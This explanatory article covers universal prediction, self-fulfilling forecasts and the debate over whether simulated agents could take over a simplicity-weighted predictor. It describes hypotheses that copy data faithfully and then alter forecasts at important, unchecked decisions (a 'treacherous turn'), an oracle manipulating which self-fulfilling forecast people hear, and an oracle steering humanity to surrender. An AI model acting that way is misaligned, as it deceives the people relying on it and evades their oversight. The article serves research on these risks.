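# Malign universal-prior arguments and self-fulfilling forecasts

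## What are a universal predictor and a self-fulfilling forecast?

A universal predictor is an idealized method for forecasting any sequence of data that a computer program could generate. It treats every such program as a possible explanation of the data and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and theorists still use it as a standard for ideal learning. A self-fulfilling forecast is one that becomes correct because people hear it and act on it. For example, if enough depositors believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails.

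Universal prediction comes from the theory of computation, and its theorems assume that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. The idea of self-fulfilling forecasts comes from economics and sociology, where the influence of forecasts on events is the central problem. Both ideas apply when people respond to a powerful predictor's forecasts.

### Programs as hypotheses

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) treats estimating the chance of rain tomorrow from the weather so far and finding the number that continues 1, 4, 9, 16 as the same problem, that of continuing a string of symbols. It explains how Solomonoff solved this problem in principle. His solution keeps every explanation that agrees with the facts, as Epicurus advised, and gives simpler explanations more weight, following Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest.

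Simplicity here means having a short description. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One is all 9s, so the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely. The other is random and has no description much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string on a fixed universal computer (one that can imitate any other computer). Similarly, the K of a probability distribution is the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

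The universal prior turns program lengths into probabilities. Imagine that a universal computer reads its program from a tape, and that a fair coin decides every bit on the tape. The flips spell out a given 10-bit program with probability 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, and each further bit of length halves the chance. The probability that the computer's output begins with the string x is then

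M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

No program in the sum is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1. Hutter also gives a second form, in which each hypothesis is a computable probability distribution ν with prior weight 2^(−K(ν)). The predictor's probability for a string x, written ξ(x), is then the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give x. The two forms agree up to a constant factor.

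Solomonoff induction updates this mixture by Bayes' rule as data arrive. After each new symbol, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose that only two programs reproduce all the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their prior weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so their rescaled weights are 8/9 and 1/9. These weights stay the same until the programs print different symbols. If the shorter program prints 1 next and the longer one prints 0, the mixture gives 1 a probability of about 0.89. If a 0 appears, the shorter program's weight falls to 0 and the longer one's rises to 1.

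Hypotheses that assign probabilities can catch up more gradually. A 13-bit hypothesis starts with one-eighth the weight of a 10-bit rival. If it gives each observed symbol twice the probability that the rival does, the two will have equal weight after three symbols.

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the constant is small. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however irregular, someone could design a universal computer on which its complexity is 1. They set such computers aside as unnatural but concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". The two programs in the example differ in length by only three bits, so switching computers could easily change which one is shorter.

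### The guarantee and its premise

The case for the universal prior rests largely on a limit to its errors. The usual measure of error is log loss: a forecaster who gave probability 1/2 to what happened loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits. Suppose the data come from some computable distribution μ. Since μ is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture, the mixture's probability for any string x is at least the part that μ contributes:

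ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

Taking logarithms turns this into a comparison of losses. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits, however long the string. Hutter states the result for expected loss and shows that no other reasonable prior can improve on it by more than a constant. If the 13-bit program in the example is the true source, the mixture's excess loss is at most 13 bits. The moment of disagreement accounts for about 3.2 of those bits (log₂ 9).

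A finite total forces the errors towards zero in the long run, but Hutter notes that the bound guarantees nothing about the next symbol in particular. After n ones in a row, the predictor's probability for a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which jumps whenever n has a short description. So a universal predictor given a record of the sun rising every morning assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on an unremarkable day nearby. The jumps are small, and the bound limits their number. Still, anyone who relies on the predictor at one critical moment has less protection than the finite total might lead them to expect.

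The guarantee also assumes that μ does not depend on what the predictor announces. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* states this condition explicitly: "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." Hutter also let the system act and incur losses that depended on its actions, but at first he kept μ independent of those actions. He needed a separate model, designed for agents, to handle outputs that change the data.

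The inequality still holds when forecasts influence the data, because it compares two sets of forecasts on the same string, whatever produced that string. But the assumption that the true source is among the hypotheses can fail. If the chance of tomorrow's event depends on today's forecast, the source of the data is a rule that takes the predictor's forecasts as input. No program can calculate the universal predictor's forecasts exactly, so the mixture may contain no hypothesis that matches that rule.

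Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove this incomputability with a source that reacts to forecasts. If a program could calculate the forecasts, another program could use it to print 0 whenever the forecast gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and print 1 otherwise. The printed symbol would never have a forecast probability above 1/2, so the predictor would lose at least one bit at every step. But the sequence would come from a program of finite length, and the bound allows only a finite total loss on such a sequence. This contradiction shows that no program can calculate the forecasts. A computer can still approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) each time one finishes printing x.

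Hypotheses that depend on the predictor's own forecasts need a different setting. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses one in which programs can consult an oracle about other programs that consult the same oracle.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sources that react to forecasts are common in social life. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The site displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, since a report of a clear road attracts drivers who fill it up.

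A reaction function describes such cases exactly. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let g(p) be the probability that the event has once people have heard p and responded. If nobody responds, g is constant and its value is the only correct forecast. In every case, a forecast that is still correct after its announcement must satisfy

g(p) = p.

Such a forecast is self-consistent, and p is a fixed point of g. On a graph, the fixed points are where the curve of g meets the diagonal.

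The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered this argument for prices. Herbert Simon answered it the same year for election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the core of the proof that a correct public forecast can exist with a line drawn across a square. The line shows the outcome g for each announced forecast, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The diagonal from bottom left to top right shows where the outcome equals the forecast. If g is continuous, the line must touch the diagonal, so at least one correct public forecast exists.

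If the reaction function is not continuous, a self-fulfilling forecast may not exist. The contrary program in Leike and Hutter's proof amounts to a reaction function that equals 1 for announcements up to 1/2 and 0 above that, so no announcement equals the probability it produces. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty: a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

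The 1954 proofs gave no practical method for finding a correct forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, provides one that learns from observed reactions. It may randomize its forecasts somewhat, and it works even when reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. Its predictions are calibrated, so events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. But Perdomo also proves that calibrated predictions can be as inaccurate as any available. For example, an event might be certain if the forecast is 1, impossible if the forecast is 0, and a coin toss if the forecast is 1/2. All three forecasts are self-consistent, but the forecast of 1/2 is useless for predicting the outcome.

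### A startup with three correct forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig's reaction function is

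g(p) = p − (25/12)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(p + 1/3),

which equals p at those three values and nowhere else between 0 and 1.

The three differ in what happens after a small mistake. Suppose the oracle announces a number slightly off a fixed point, works out the chance of success that would result, announces that instead, and repeats this. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by roughly the slope of g there, so the distance shrinks toward zero if the slope is between 0 and 1 and grows if the slope is above 1.

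| Fixed point | Slope of g | Repeated announcements that start nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | return to 0.1, with the gap halving each round |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | drift away, down to 0.1 or up to 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | return to 0.9, more slowly |

The points 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, and 0.8 is an unstable threshold between their basins. Any start below 0.8 ends at 0.1 and any start above it ends at 0.9. Heitzig puts the founder's chance at 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer at all. From there the announcements run 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and on down towards 0.1. A start at 0.81 would creep up to 0.9 instead. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "performatively stable" for self-consistency alone, a label that would fit 0.8 as well.)

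Accuracy does not determine which of the three numbers the oracle should give. Each is exactly right once announced, so each has zero excess log loss, the quantity that the universal predictor's guarantee limits. Raw log loss is higher at 0.8, where even a perfect forecaster loses 0.72 bits on average. But it is 0.47 bits at both 0.1 and 0.9, even though the founder will probably fail if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably succeed if it announces 0.9.

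Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists, but if there are several, something else must determine which one people will hear. This tie-breaker might be a rule the designers wrote down, or just the number from which a search happened to start. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use the choice for its own ends, and the proposed remedy is to have the oracle report a set of values instead of a single number.

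A universal predictor ranks its hypotheses by simplicity. Some writers distrust that ranking even where forecasts don't affect the data. They argue that a short program could describe a whole world whose inhabitants reproduce the predictor's data in order to steer its forecasts. If these writers are right, does the same worry apply to choosing among forecasts that would each come true, where simplicity looks like a natural tie-breaker?

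Nobody can run a universal predictor, and trained neural networks at best approximate one. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much the guarantee weakens when a predictor's log loss, averaged over sources in proportion to their universal prior weights, is within η bits of the ideal. The extra prediction error, averaged in the same way, stays of order η. For a single source μ it can reach the order of η · 2^(K(μ)), which doubles with every bit of complexity. To show this, Li and Teng took an opening that the mixture rates as very improbable and replaced a long run of the forecasts after it with coin tosses. This hardly changes the average error, but the full extra error occurs on a source that always begins that way. Their sources, like Hutter's, are unaffected by the forecasts. Does either lesson, about simplicity or about self-fulfilling forecasts, hold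 for a trained network whose forecasts people act on?

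## How could simulated agents gain control of a simplicity-weighted predictor?

In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some short programs could gain control of a universal predictor's most important forecasts. Suppose engineers feed a camera's output to the predictor and base economically significant decisions on its forecasts of the next bits. Many programs reproduce the camera's record so far, but Christiano thought most of the weight would probably go to those whose output comes from intelligent beings in other universes, who copy the record so they can influence later forecasts.

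Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, filled in the steps of the argument and added examples, including a deliberately awkward programming language. Programmers must type each letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks, and one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Using that command saves only one character in a one-line greeting, but far more in a long program. The shortest version of nearly any program therefore uses the command once and puts everything else in quotation marks. If the awkward language had safety features that Python lacks, its shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that prints a given record may work in a way the predictor's user never intended, such as by simulating another universe.

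### From a short program to an altered forecast

Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and it outputs what the simulated person types. The predictor weights programs only by length, so slow programs aren't penalized. The third program may be shorter than the first two, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth did. The fourth could be shorter still if the other universe is simple enough.

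Very short programs can simulate universes with complicated histories. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours, takes only a few bytes in a suitable language. Christiano and Xu expect evolution to produce intelligent agents in many simple universes, and some of those agents to spread until they control much of the space around them. Because the agents develop from the universe's physics, their intelligence adds nothing to the program's length.

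The program needs a rule that turns the universe's history into output, such as "print the state of this cell every million steps". In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could make that program print any message by moving the iron. This rule is too complicated for the predictor to give it much weight. But agents who understood their own physics could work out which output rules are short and take control of the places those rules sample. They wouldn't need to know which rule was the real one, because they could send the same message through many of them.

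Some simulated agents might try to control a predictor to gain influence in other universes. Xu imagines someone asking a predictor which program to write and run next. Agents who controlled the answer could supply a program that served their own values, or even one that recreated them. Christiano therefore expects them to search other universes for places where the universal prior guides important decisions. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, asks how they could do so, given that no program can compute the prior. Christiano points out that if only one in a thousand civilizations tries to gain influence this way, the hypothesis becomes just 10 bits more complex, so the argument doesn't need every civilization to try.

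Once the agents find a suitable place, they copy its data into their own output. A mistake would reduce their hypothesis's weight, so they copy faithfully until a decision they care about approaches, and then they change the output. Christiano calls this the treacherous turn. Xu argues that the switch doesn't make the program longer, because the program contains no instruction to switch. The agents' decisions to copy the data and later to alter it both follow from the same short description of their universe.

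An altered forecast is usually wrong, and the hypothesis loses its weight when the real data arrive. In this version of the argument, the simulators therefore give up weight in exchange for influence. Xu also speculates about agents who simply value accurate prediction and might use their influence to make our universe more predictable.

### Comparing the description lengths

Malign hypotheses matter only if they are short enough to compete with honest ones. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory. It uses Wyeth's names for the two universes: people in Predictoria use the predictor, and agents in Adversaria want to influence it. Dai assumes that both follow the same laws of physics from different starting conditions. The honest hypothesis says that the data come from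 the real Predictoria, and its length is

K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the planet where the predictor is).

The hypothesis that the data come from one of Adversaria's simulations has length

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the simulation).

The physical laws add the same length to the descriptions of the real Predictoria and a simulated one, so they cancel in the comparison. If the other terms are about equal, each simulation carries about as much weight as the real Predictoria. Dai supposes that Adversaria has colonized its universe and runs a trillion simulations, which together have far more weight than the original. The machinery that runs them adds no length, because it develops from the universe's starting conditions. But Dai also has to assume that civilizations like Predictoria's fairly often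 turn into civilizations like Adversaria's.

A trillion copies of a simulation help if the pointer gives a position in space. Every position takes about the same number of bits to specify, so a trillion positions holding copies have a trillion times the weight of one, an advantage of about 40 bits. If the pointer is a description, such as "the simulation nearest the oldest star", a single copy would serve just as well. Singling out one of a trillion similar copies would take about 40 more bits, which cancels the gain.

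Adversaria's inhabitants must also choose to simulate Predictoria rather than some other world. Wyeth notes that if Predictoria isn't simple, they would have to run far more simulations to include it. The following example uses invented bit counts, with a separate one for this choice.

| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 200 | 40 |
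| Starting conditions | 100 | 30 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 20 |
| The inhabitants try to influence predictors | – | 10 |
| They copy this data stream and not another | – | 490 |
| Total | 600 | 590 |

The simulators would need 600 bits, the full length of the honest hypothesis, to pick this stream out of all possible streams. They need only 490 because they ignore streams that don't guide important decisions, which saves 110 bits in this example. The other four entries in their column add up to 100 bits. The malign hypothesis is therefore shorter whenever the saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the simulators' universe, their output rule and their plan.

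A 10-bit advantage gives the malign hypothesis 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, or 99.9% of their combined weight. The ratio stays the same while the simulators copy faithfully. When they alter a bit, the predictor gives the true bit a probability of about 0.001 and incurs 10 bits of log loss, well within the 600 bits that the universal predictor's error bound allows.

If Adversaria's starting conditions take 10 more bits to describe, the two hypotheses have equal weight. If they take 20 more, the honest hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight. Increasing the total length by about 3% is therefore enough to take the simulators from almost complete control to almost none.

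Nobody can estimate the real lengths that precisely. Xu reports programs for the Game of Life of 6 to 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the smallest because simulators can concentrate on predictors whose version of the universal prior happens to make the simulators' own universe simple. Adding 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and 2 for an output rule gives 16 bytes, or 128 bits, but Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) reasonable.

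Concentrating in this way also saves bits. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, so ignoring the others saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves another 10. The total of 30 to 40 bits is less than the 128 bits Xu estimates for the simulators' universe, but it would be enough to offset Christiano's estimate. Christiano thought it plausible that simulators have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior weight among programs that do anything interesting, which corresponds to at most 20 to 30 bits.

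Xu expects much larger savings from other sources. Many programs run no universe, many universes have no observers, and many observers never use the universal prior. Xu guesses that ruling out all these cases takes at least a megabyte of raw data. But a short program can generate a megabyte of data, so that figure doesn't measure the bits saved.

Christiano had another reason to expect the simulators to do well on average across many predictors. If they copy data streams in proportion to how often each kind of stream guides an important decision, no other forecaster can have a lower average log loss across those streams. So on average, the logarithm of the simulators' weight can only rise as data arrive, until they alter something.

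A competing hypothesis without simulators would also have to concentrate on important streams. Its program would need to define "important decisions made with this prior". Christiano expected that definition to be much longer than a program that runs a simple universe and lets its inhabitants work out which decisions those are.

### Why the simulators' pointer might be shorter

Wyeth at first rejected the argument, reasoning that if correct inference from the universal prior implies that its data come from a simulation, people should take that conclusion seriously too, and no attack has taken place. Wyeth changed position after conversations with other researchers at a conference drew attention to what the prior leaves out.

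The universal prior does not include the fact that a predictor is part of the universe it predicts. Its hypotheses can take their data from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. The honest hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain on an inhabited planet. The simulators' hypothesis can leave out most of these bits, because the simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions. A prior over universes, and then over only the predictors in each universe, would shorten the honest hypothesis too, and the simulators would lose much of their advantage.

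Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point with a fable in a review of Xu's post. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being with no memories to save their world. The being quickly works out the laws of that world, but they don't explain why it sees the world from its own position and not from that of a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. Simulators who focused on its point of view would explain this, so the being concludes that simulators summoned it and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards. Kosoy argues that malign hypotheses win because they have shorter "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that connects the world to an observer's data.

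According to Wyeth, the question is then roughly whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to describe than a pointer to one particular planet and predictor in our universe, and the answer is unclear. Adversaria's advantage is that intelligent life fills its universe, so a program that already contains its physics needs few extra bits to specify "intelligence", which shortens the pointer to Predictoria.

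Specifying when the simulators intervene may make their hypothesis more complex, which would lower its weight. Dai argues that simulators can abandon a simulation after intervening in it and start a new one from an unaltered copy of Predictoria's history, so their combined weight need not fall over time. Wyeth replies that moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. A predictor that keeps seeing such moments go by without an intervention should eventually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. This could take many years, and the fear of an intervention might affect decisions in the meantime. Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

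### Expecting to be simulated

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes most of the argument without description lengths. In the story, humanity has built an honest, superintelligent oracle and is in a territorial dispute with an alien civilization. People ask the oracle how likely it is that, ten years later, their President will approve of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in. Humanity would win the war by any ordinary calculation, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust.

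The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations would take little compute, so there could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one facing a decision like this. Someone may have created it to influence real oracles that reason in the same way. It estimates that human values are unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators would probably favour the aliens. They would show the President approving if the oracle recommended giving in, and disapproving if it recommended war. The oracle therefore forecasts a better result from giving in, and humanity surrenders the territory.

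One of the two mistakes Matolcsi identifies is that the oracle's probabilities differ from those of the people who rely on it. A farmer in the surrendered territory asks why anyone who wanted only to influence the oracle would simulate a poor farmer in such detail. To the farmer, this detail is good evidence against the oracle's theory, but the oracle replies that the farmer doesn't exist apart from the one sentence the oracle has heard.

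The other mistake, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that people asked for a probability instead of an expected value, which multiplies each probability by how much depends on the outcome. A decision in the real world could affect large parts of a universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. With expected values, even if the oracle assigned a very high probability to being in a simulation, the unlikely case in which it was in the real world could determine its advice.

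Matolcsi's version uses Solomonoff induction only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so comparing the two groups would require a way to weight them. The universal prior does this by giving more weight to universes, and moments within them, that have short descriptions. Matolcsi's simulators gain influence by running many simulations in a large universe, whereas those in the original argument may need only one simulation, provided that it has a short enough description in a simple universe.

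On this view, several disputed questions don't matter, including whether civilizations can arise in very simple programs and how anyone could use a prior that nobody can compute. The simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the oracle would need only reasonable guesses about them. Kosoy also thinks the problem goes beyond Solomonoff induction and threatens any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can work out which civilizations simple universes tend to produce.

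In Matolcsi's version, the oracle's answer depends on uncertain estimates of how many simulations other civilizations run and what their creators want, and Matolcsi chose both to suit the story. If human values had been the common ones, the same reasoning would have favoured war. Matolcsi also doubts that this will matter in practice in the near future, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

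## Which objections to that argument are strongest?

The strongest objections concern description lengths, because an overlooked requirement that adds a few dozen bits could leave the simulators with almost no weight. Critics also appeal to the predictor's error bound, the impossibility of computing its forecasts, and the idea that a predictor should believe in simulators if the evidence favours them. These objections limit what simulators could do, but they don't rule out a single well-chosen intervention.

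### Error bounds and well-timed mistakes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a review of Xu's post that malign hypotheses conflict with the universal predictor's error bound. In any world that a computer could generate, the predictor does as well as the best program once it has enough data. Simulators who alter forecasts do worse than that program, so they lose their influence. Wentworth concluded that engineers could remove the problem by feeding the predictor enough data before asking it anything, although nobody can compute how much is enough.

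Waiting doesn't help the engineers rule out simulators who copy the data faithfully. Christiano replied that the simulators only need to recognize important decisions on which people get no feedback, and alter the forecasts for those. He agreed that malign hypotheses wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a mistake.

The bound limits the total error, but not when errors occur or how much they harm the user. Suppose the true source takes 600 bits to describe and malign hypotheses have a million times the weight of the honest one. An altered forecast then gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million. The resulting loss is 20 bits, a thirtieth of what the bound allows. Averaged over a million forecasts, that is 0.00002 bits each, too little for an ordinary test of accuracy to detect. If that one forecast persuaded someone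 to run a dangerous program, the predictor's excellent record would not prevent the harm.

The limit on the predictor's future excess loss does shrink as errors accumulate. If the honest hypothesis is correct and now has weight w, that loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, or ten bits at a weight of 1/1,024. Simulators can cause all ten bits of loss in one forecast, or they can take turns. If hypotheses with half the total weight err each time, the predictor will, on ten separate occasions, give a probability of 1/2 to an event that is certain to happen, and then only the honest hypothesis will be left.

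*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) bounds the errors that can still occur after some data have arrived. The bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the source given those data, plus a term for how untypical of the source the data are. The number of bits can only fall as data accumulate, but engineers can't compute it, so they can't tell when it has become too small to allow a serious error.

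In 2025 the same dispute arose in the comments under Wyeth's post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter proposed a version of the predictor that a computer could run, with limits on the length and running time of its programs. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor within those limits by at most the length of that predictor. A second commenter answered that a program containing an agent with its own goals can also have a very low average error, and that the agent can choose when to make its deliberate mistakes. Some false forecasts would go unpenalized, because if the agent wrongly predicts that an action will lead to disaster and people therefore avoid it, they never find out that the forecast was wrong. The second commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of why error bounds would exclude such programs.

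The bound therefore limits how often simulators can mislead people, but it does little to protect a one-time decision. Wentworth came to agree that feedback was closer to the central issue. On that view, engineers would need training data with known right answers for every kind of decision that a malign agent could recognize.

### Predicting a predictor that no program can compute

The simulators live inside a program, and no program can calculate the universal predictor's forecasts. nostalgebraist argues that this leaves them without a usable target. They can't simulate a universe where someone uses the exact universal prior, because that universe isn't computable. They can simulate one where someone uses an approximation, but nobody has shown that their behaviour, which affects the exact prior, would also affect the approximation.

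Practical approximations would probably favour fast programs, because simulating whole galaxies before printing a bit would take longer than most people would wait. They would therefore give little weight to the simulators' universe. If an approximation did include that universe, the simulators would have to simulate a world that contained a slower simulation of themselves. By the time this inner copy reached the moment when someone reads its output, that moment would be far in the simulators' past, and they could no longer change it.

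Simulators might reason about predictors in general and skip the detailed simulation. Two replies to nostalgebraist illustrate this with analogies. One compares the simulators to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how officials decide whom to trust and can exploit the other experts' weaknesses without building a copy of the government. In the other, several people each receive different facts about a pyramid and must find its volume. A skilled participant can work out, without modelling anyone's brain, which of the others have enough information to solve the problem.

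nostalgebraist answered that small errors of approximation can have large effects. Air moving past a wing forms a thin layer at the surface, and a theory that omits the layer gets the forces on the wing wrong, however thin the layer is. Here, an approximate predictor contains simulators who study a coarser approximation, which contains simulators who study a still coarser one. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small along this chain. The commenter who had suggested the ten experts accepted that such a failure would defeat the argument, but thought it unlikely. Some chess programs find good moves even though they treat the later moves in a game as random.

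Charlie Steiner, who published a rough calculation about the malign prior in 2022, found a way for simulators to avoid part of the difficulty. The simulators could run a universe only until someone first consults the predictor, then copy the data that person has into their own output. To continue past the consultation, they could simulate what follows from each possible answer. Specifying the right continuation adds one bit to their hypothesis for each bit of the answer. Rival computable hypotheses generally can't predict the answer either, so they need the same number of extra bits.

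This works better for copying data than for choosing a useful lie. To learn which forecast serves them, simulators must work out each forecast's consequences, perhaps over centuries, in a world they can't fully simulate. In a 2018 exchange with another critic, Christiano conceded that if accurate prediction requires computationally demanding and exact historical simulation, the universal prior might be benign once it has real data. So the computability objection makes precise and repeated control doubtful. It is weaker against one crude intervention at the first important consultation, and it has no force against Matolcsi's version of the argument.

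### Estimates of how many bits the simulators need

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argues that malign models don't make up most of the universal prior. Cohen pictures a computer with work tapes, where a simulated universe develops, and an output tape, which the program writes but never reads. The universe's inhabitants exist on the work tapes, so nothing they observe depends on the output. For every program that prints 1 in some situation, an equally likely program prints 0 instead. Cohen concludes that the inhabitants can't learn which parts of their world affect the output, or in which direction.

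They would also have little reason to focus on simple, unimportant places. A much shorter program could print the contents of a simple place, so a program with a large weight probably reads something more complicated. Controlling what it reads could mean changing things the inhabitants value. And if they thought someone was running their program only while its output matched real data, they would expect a false output to end their world, and most of them would presumably object to producing one.

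Christiano's answer to the problem of direction is convincing. Suppose the simulators encode the whole record in photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0, and add the bit they want people to expect. A program that swaps the two frequencies prints the record with every bit reversed, so the predictor discards it. Any program that reproduces the record correctly also prints the final bit as intended. The simulators can try many output rules at once. The honest hypothesis has a similar handicap, because nobody designed the camera to suit the short program that describes our universe. Christiano added that no one needs to be running the simulators' world. The predictor may only be reasoning about it, in which case a false output would not end that world.

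Acting rarely also reduces the simulators' share of the weight only slightly. Christiano considers simulators who have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model and decide to act in only half the cases. Their advantage falls to 500 to 1, and their share falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Cohen then estimated, in bits, how the simulators compare with a rival program that contains no agents and selects important data streams directly. The rival therefore gets the simulators' main saving but never alters a forecast. The ranges are Cohen's 50% intervals for what each estimate would be after an hour's thought.

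| What the description must include | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output hasn't begun by then | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to alter a forecast later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | – |
| Rival program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

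A deficit of 66 bits would give the simulators less than a billionth of a billionth of the rival's weight. Cohen later cut the estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a deficit of 51. But the ranges are wide enough that the simulators could outweigh the rival. Christiano also proposed a shorter malign description, which would replace the first three entries in the table with a program that searches many worlds for signals that their inhabitants built on purpose. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. Cohen also guessed that a program that searches for signals and one that searches for important decisions differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits, which is small enough that either side could be ahead.

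Steiner reached a different conclusion by comparing the simulators with a more ordinary honest hypothesis. Someone who lives for 80 years and takes in 10 million bits a second through their senses receives about 10^16 bits in total. Describing the Earth electron by electron would take around 10^51 bits, so the honest hypothesis is shorter if it describes the whole universe, perhaps in a few hundred bits, and then points to the observer. The pointer is probably the longest part, because it must pick out one observer among all the similar ones in every branch of a quantum universe.

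The simulators' pointer has to distinguish only between people who use the universal prior. If just one person in our universe ever uses it, a description of our universe is nearly enough to identify them, and the simulators win easily. If every similar observer uses it, this restriction doesn't shorten the pointer. The person most at risk is therefore the first to find a predictor based on the universal prior and use it for a decision that affects everyone else. Steiner had expected to show that the prior isn't malign, but ended up about 85% confident that it is. Steiner still regards the result as mostly a curiosity, since nobody has such a predictor.

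The two calculations are compatible. Steiner's gives good reason to think that an honest hypothesis would lose if it had to encode a full pointer to a rare observer. Cohen's rival avoids most of the bits that pointer would require, and the result then depends on a few dozen bits that nobody knows how to estimate. This comparison doesn't refute the claim that simulators *could* control the prior, but it leaves Christiano's stronger claim that they probably do uncertain.

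### What the simulators' universe must provide

According to Wyeth, the argument also requires that Adversaria, the simulators' universe, be simple and that intelligent life evolve there. If Adversaria's program defined intelligence, a shorter program could use the same definition to point to the real predictor. Life probably has to appear early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but Wyeth thinks simple solutions of this sort tend to require writing intelligence into the program.

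Adversaria's inhabitants must also care very much about universes they can't reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they need a lot of computing power. If other universes contain similar influencers, they may all have to coordinate, although none of them can compute the prior they are trying to influence. Predictoria, where people use the predictor, must be computable and preferably simple, and its people or its predictor must be able to reason at least roughly about Adversaria.

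Suppose that each of the six demands on Adversaria rules out three in four candidate universes. Together, they would add 12 bits to the length of the malign hypothesis. If the example that gave the simulators a 10-bit lead had ignored all six, the simulators would instead trail by 2 bits, and their share of the weight would fall from 99.9% to 20%.

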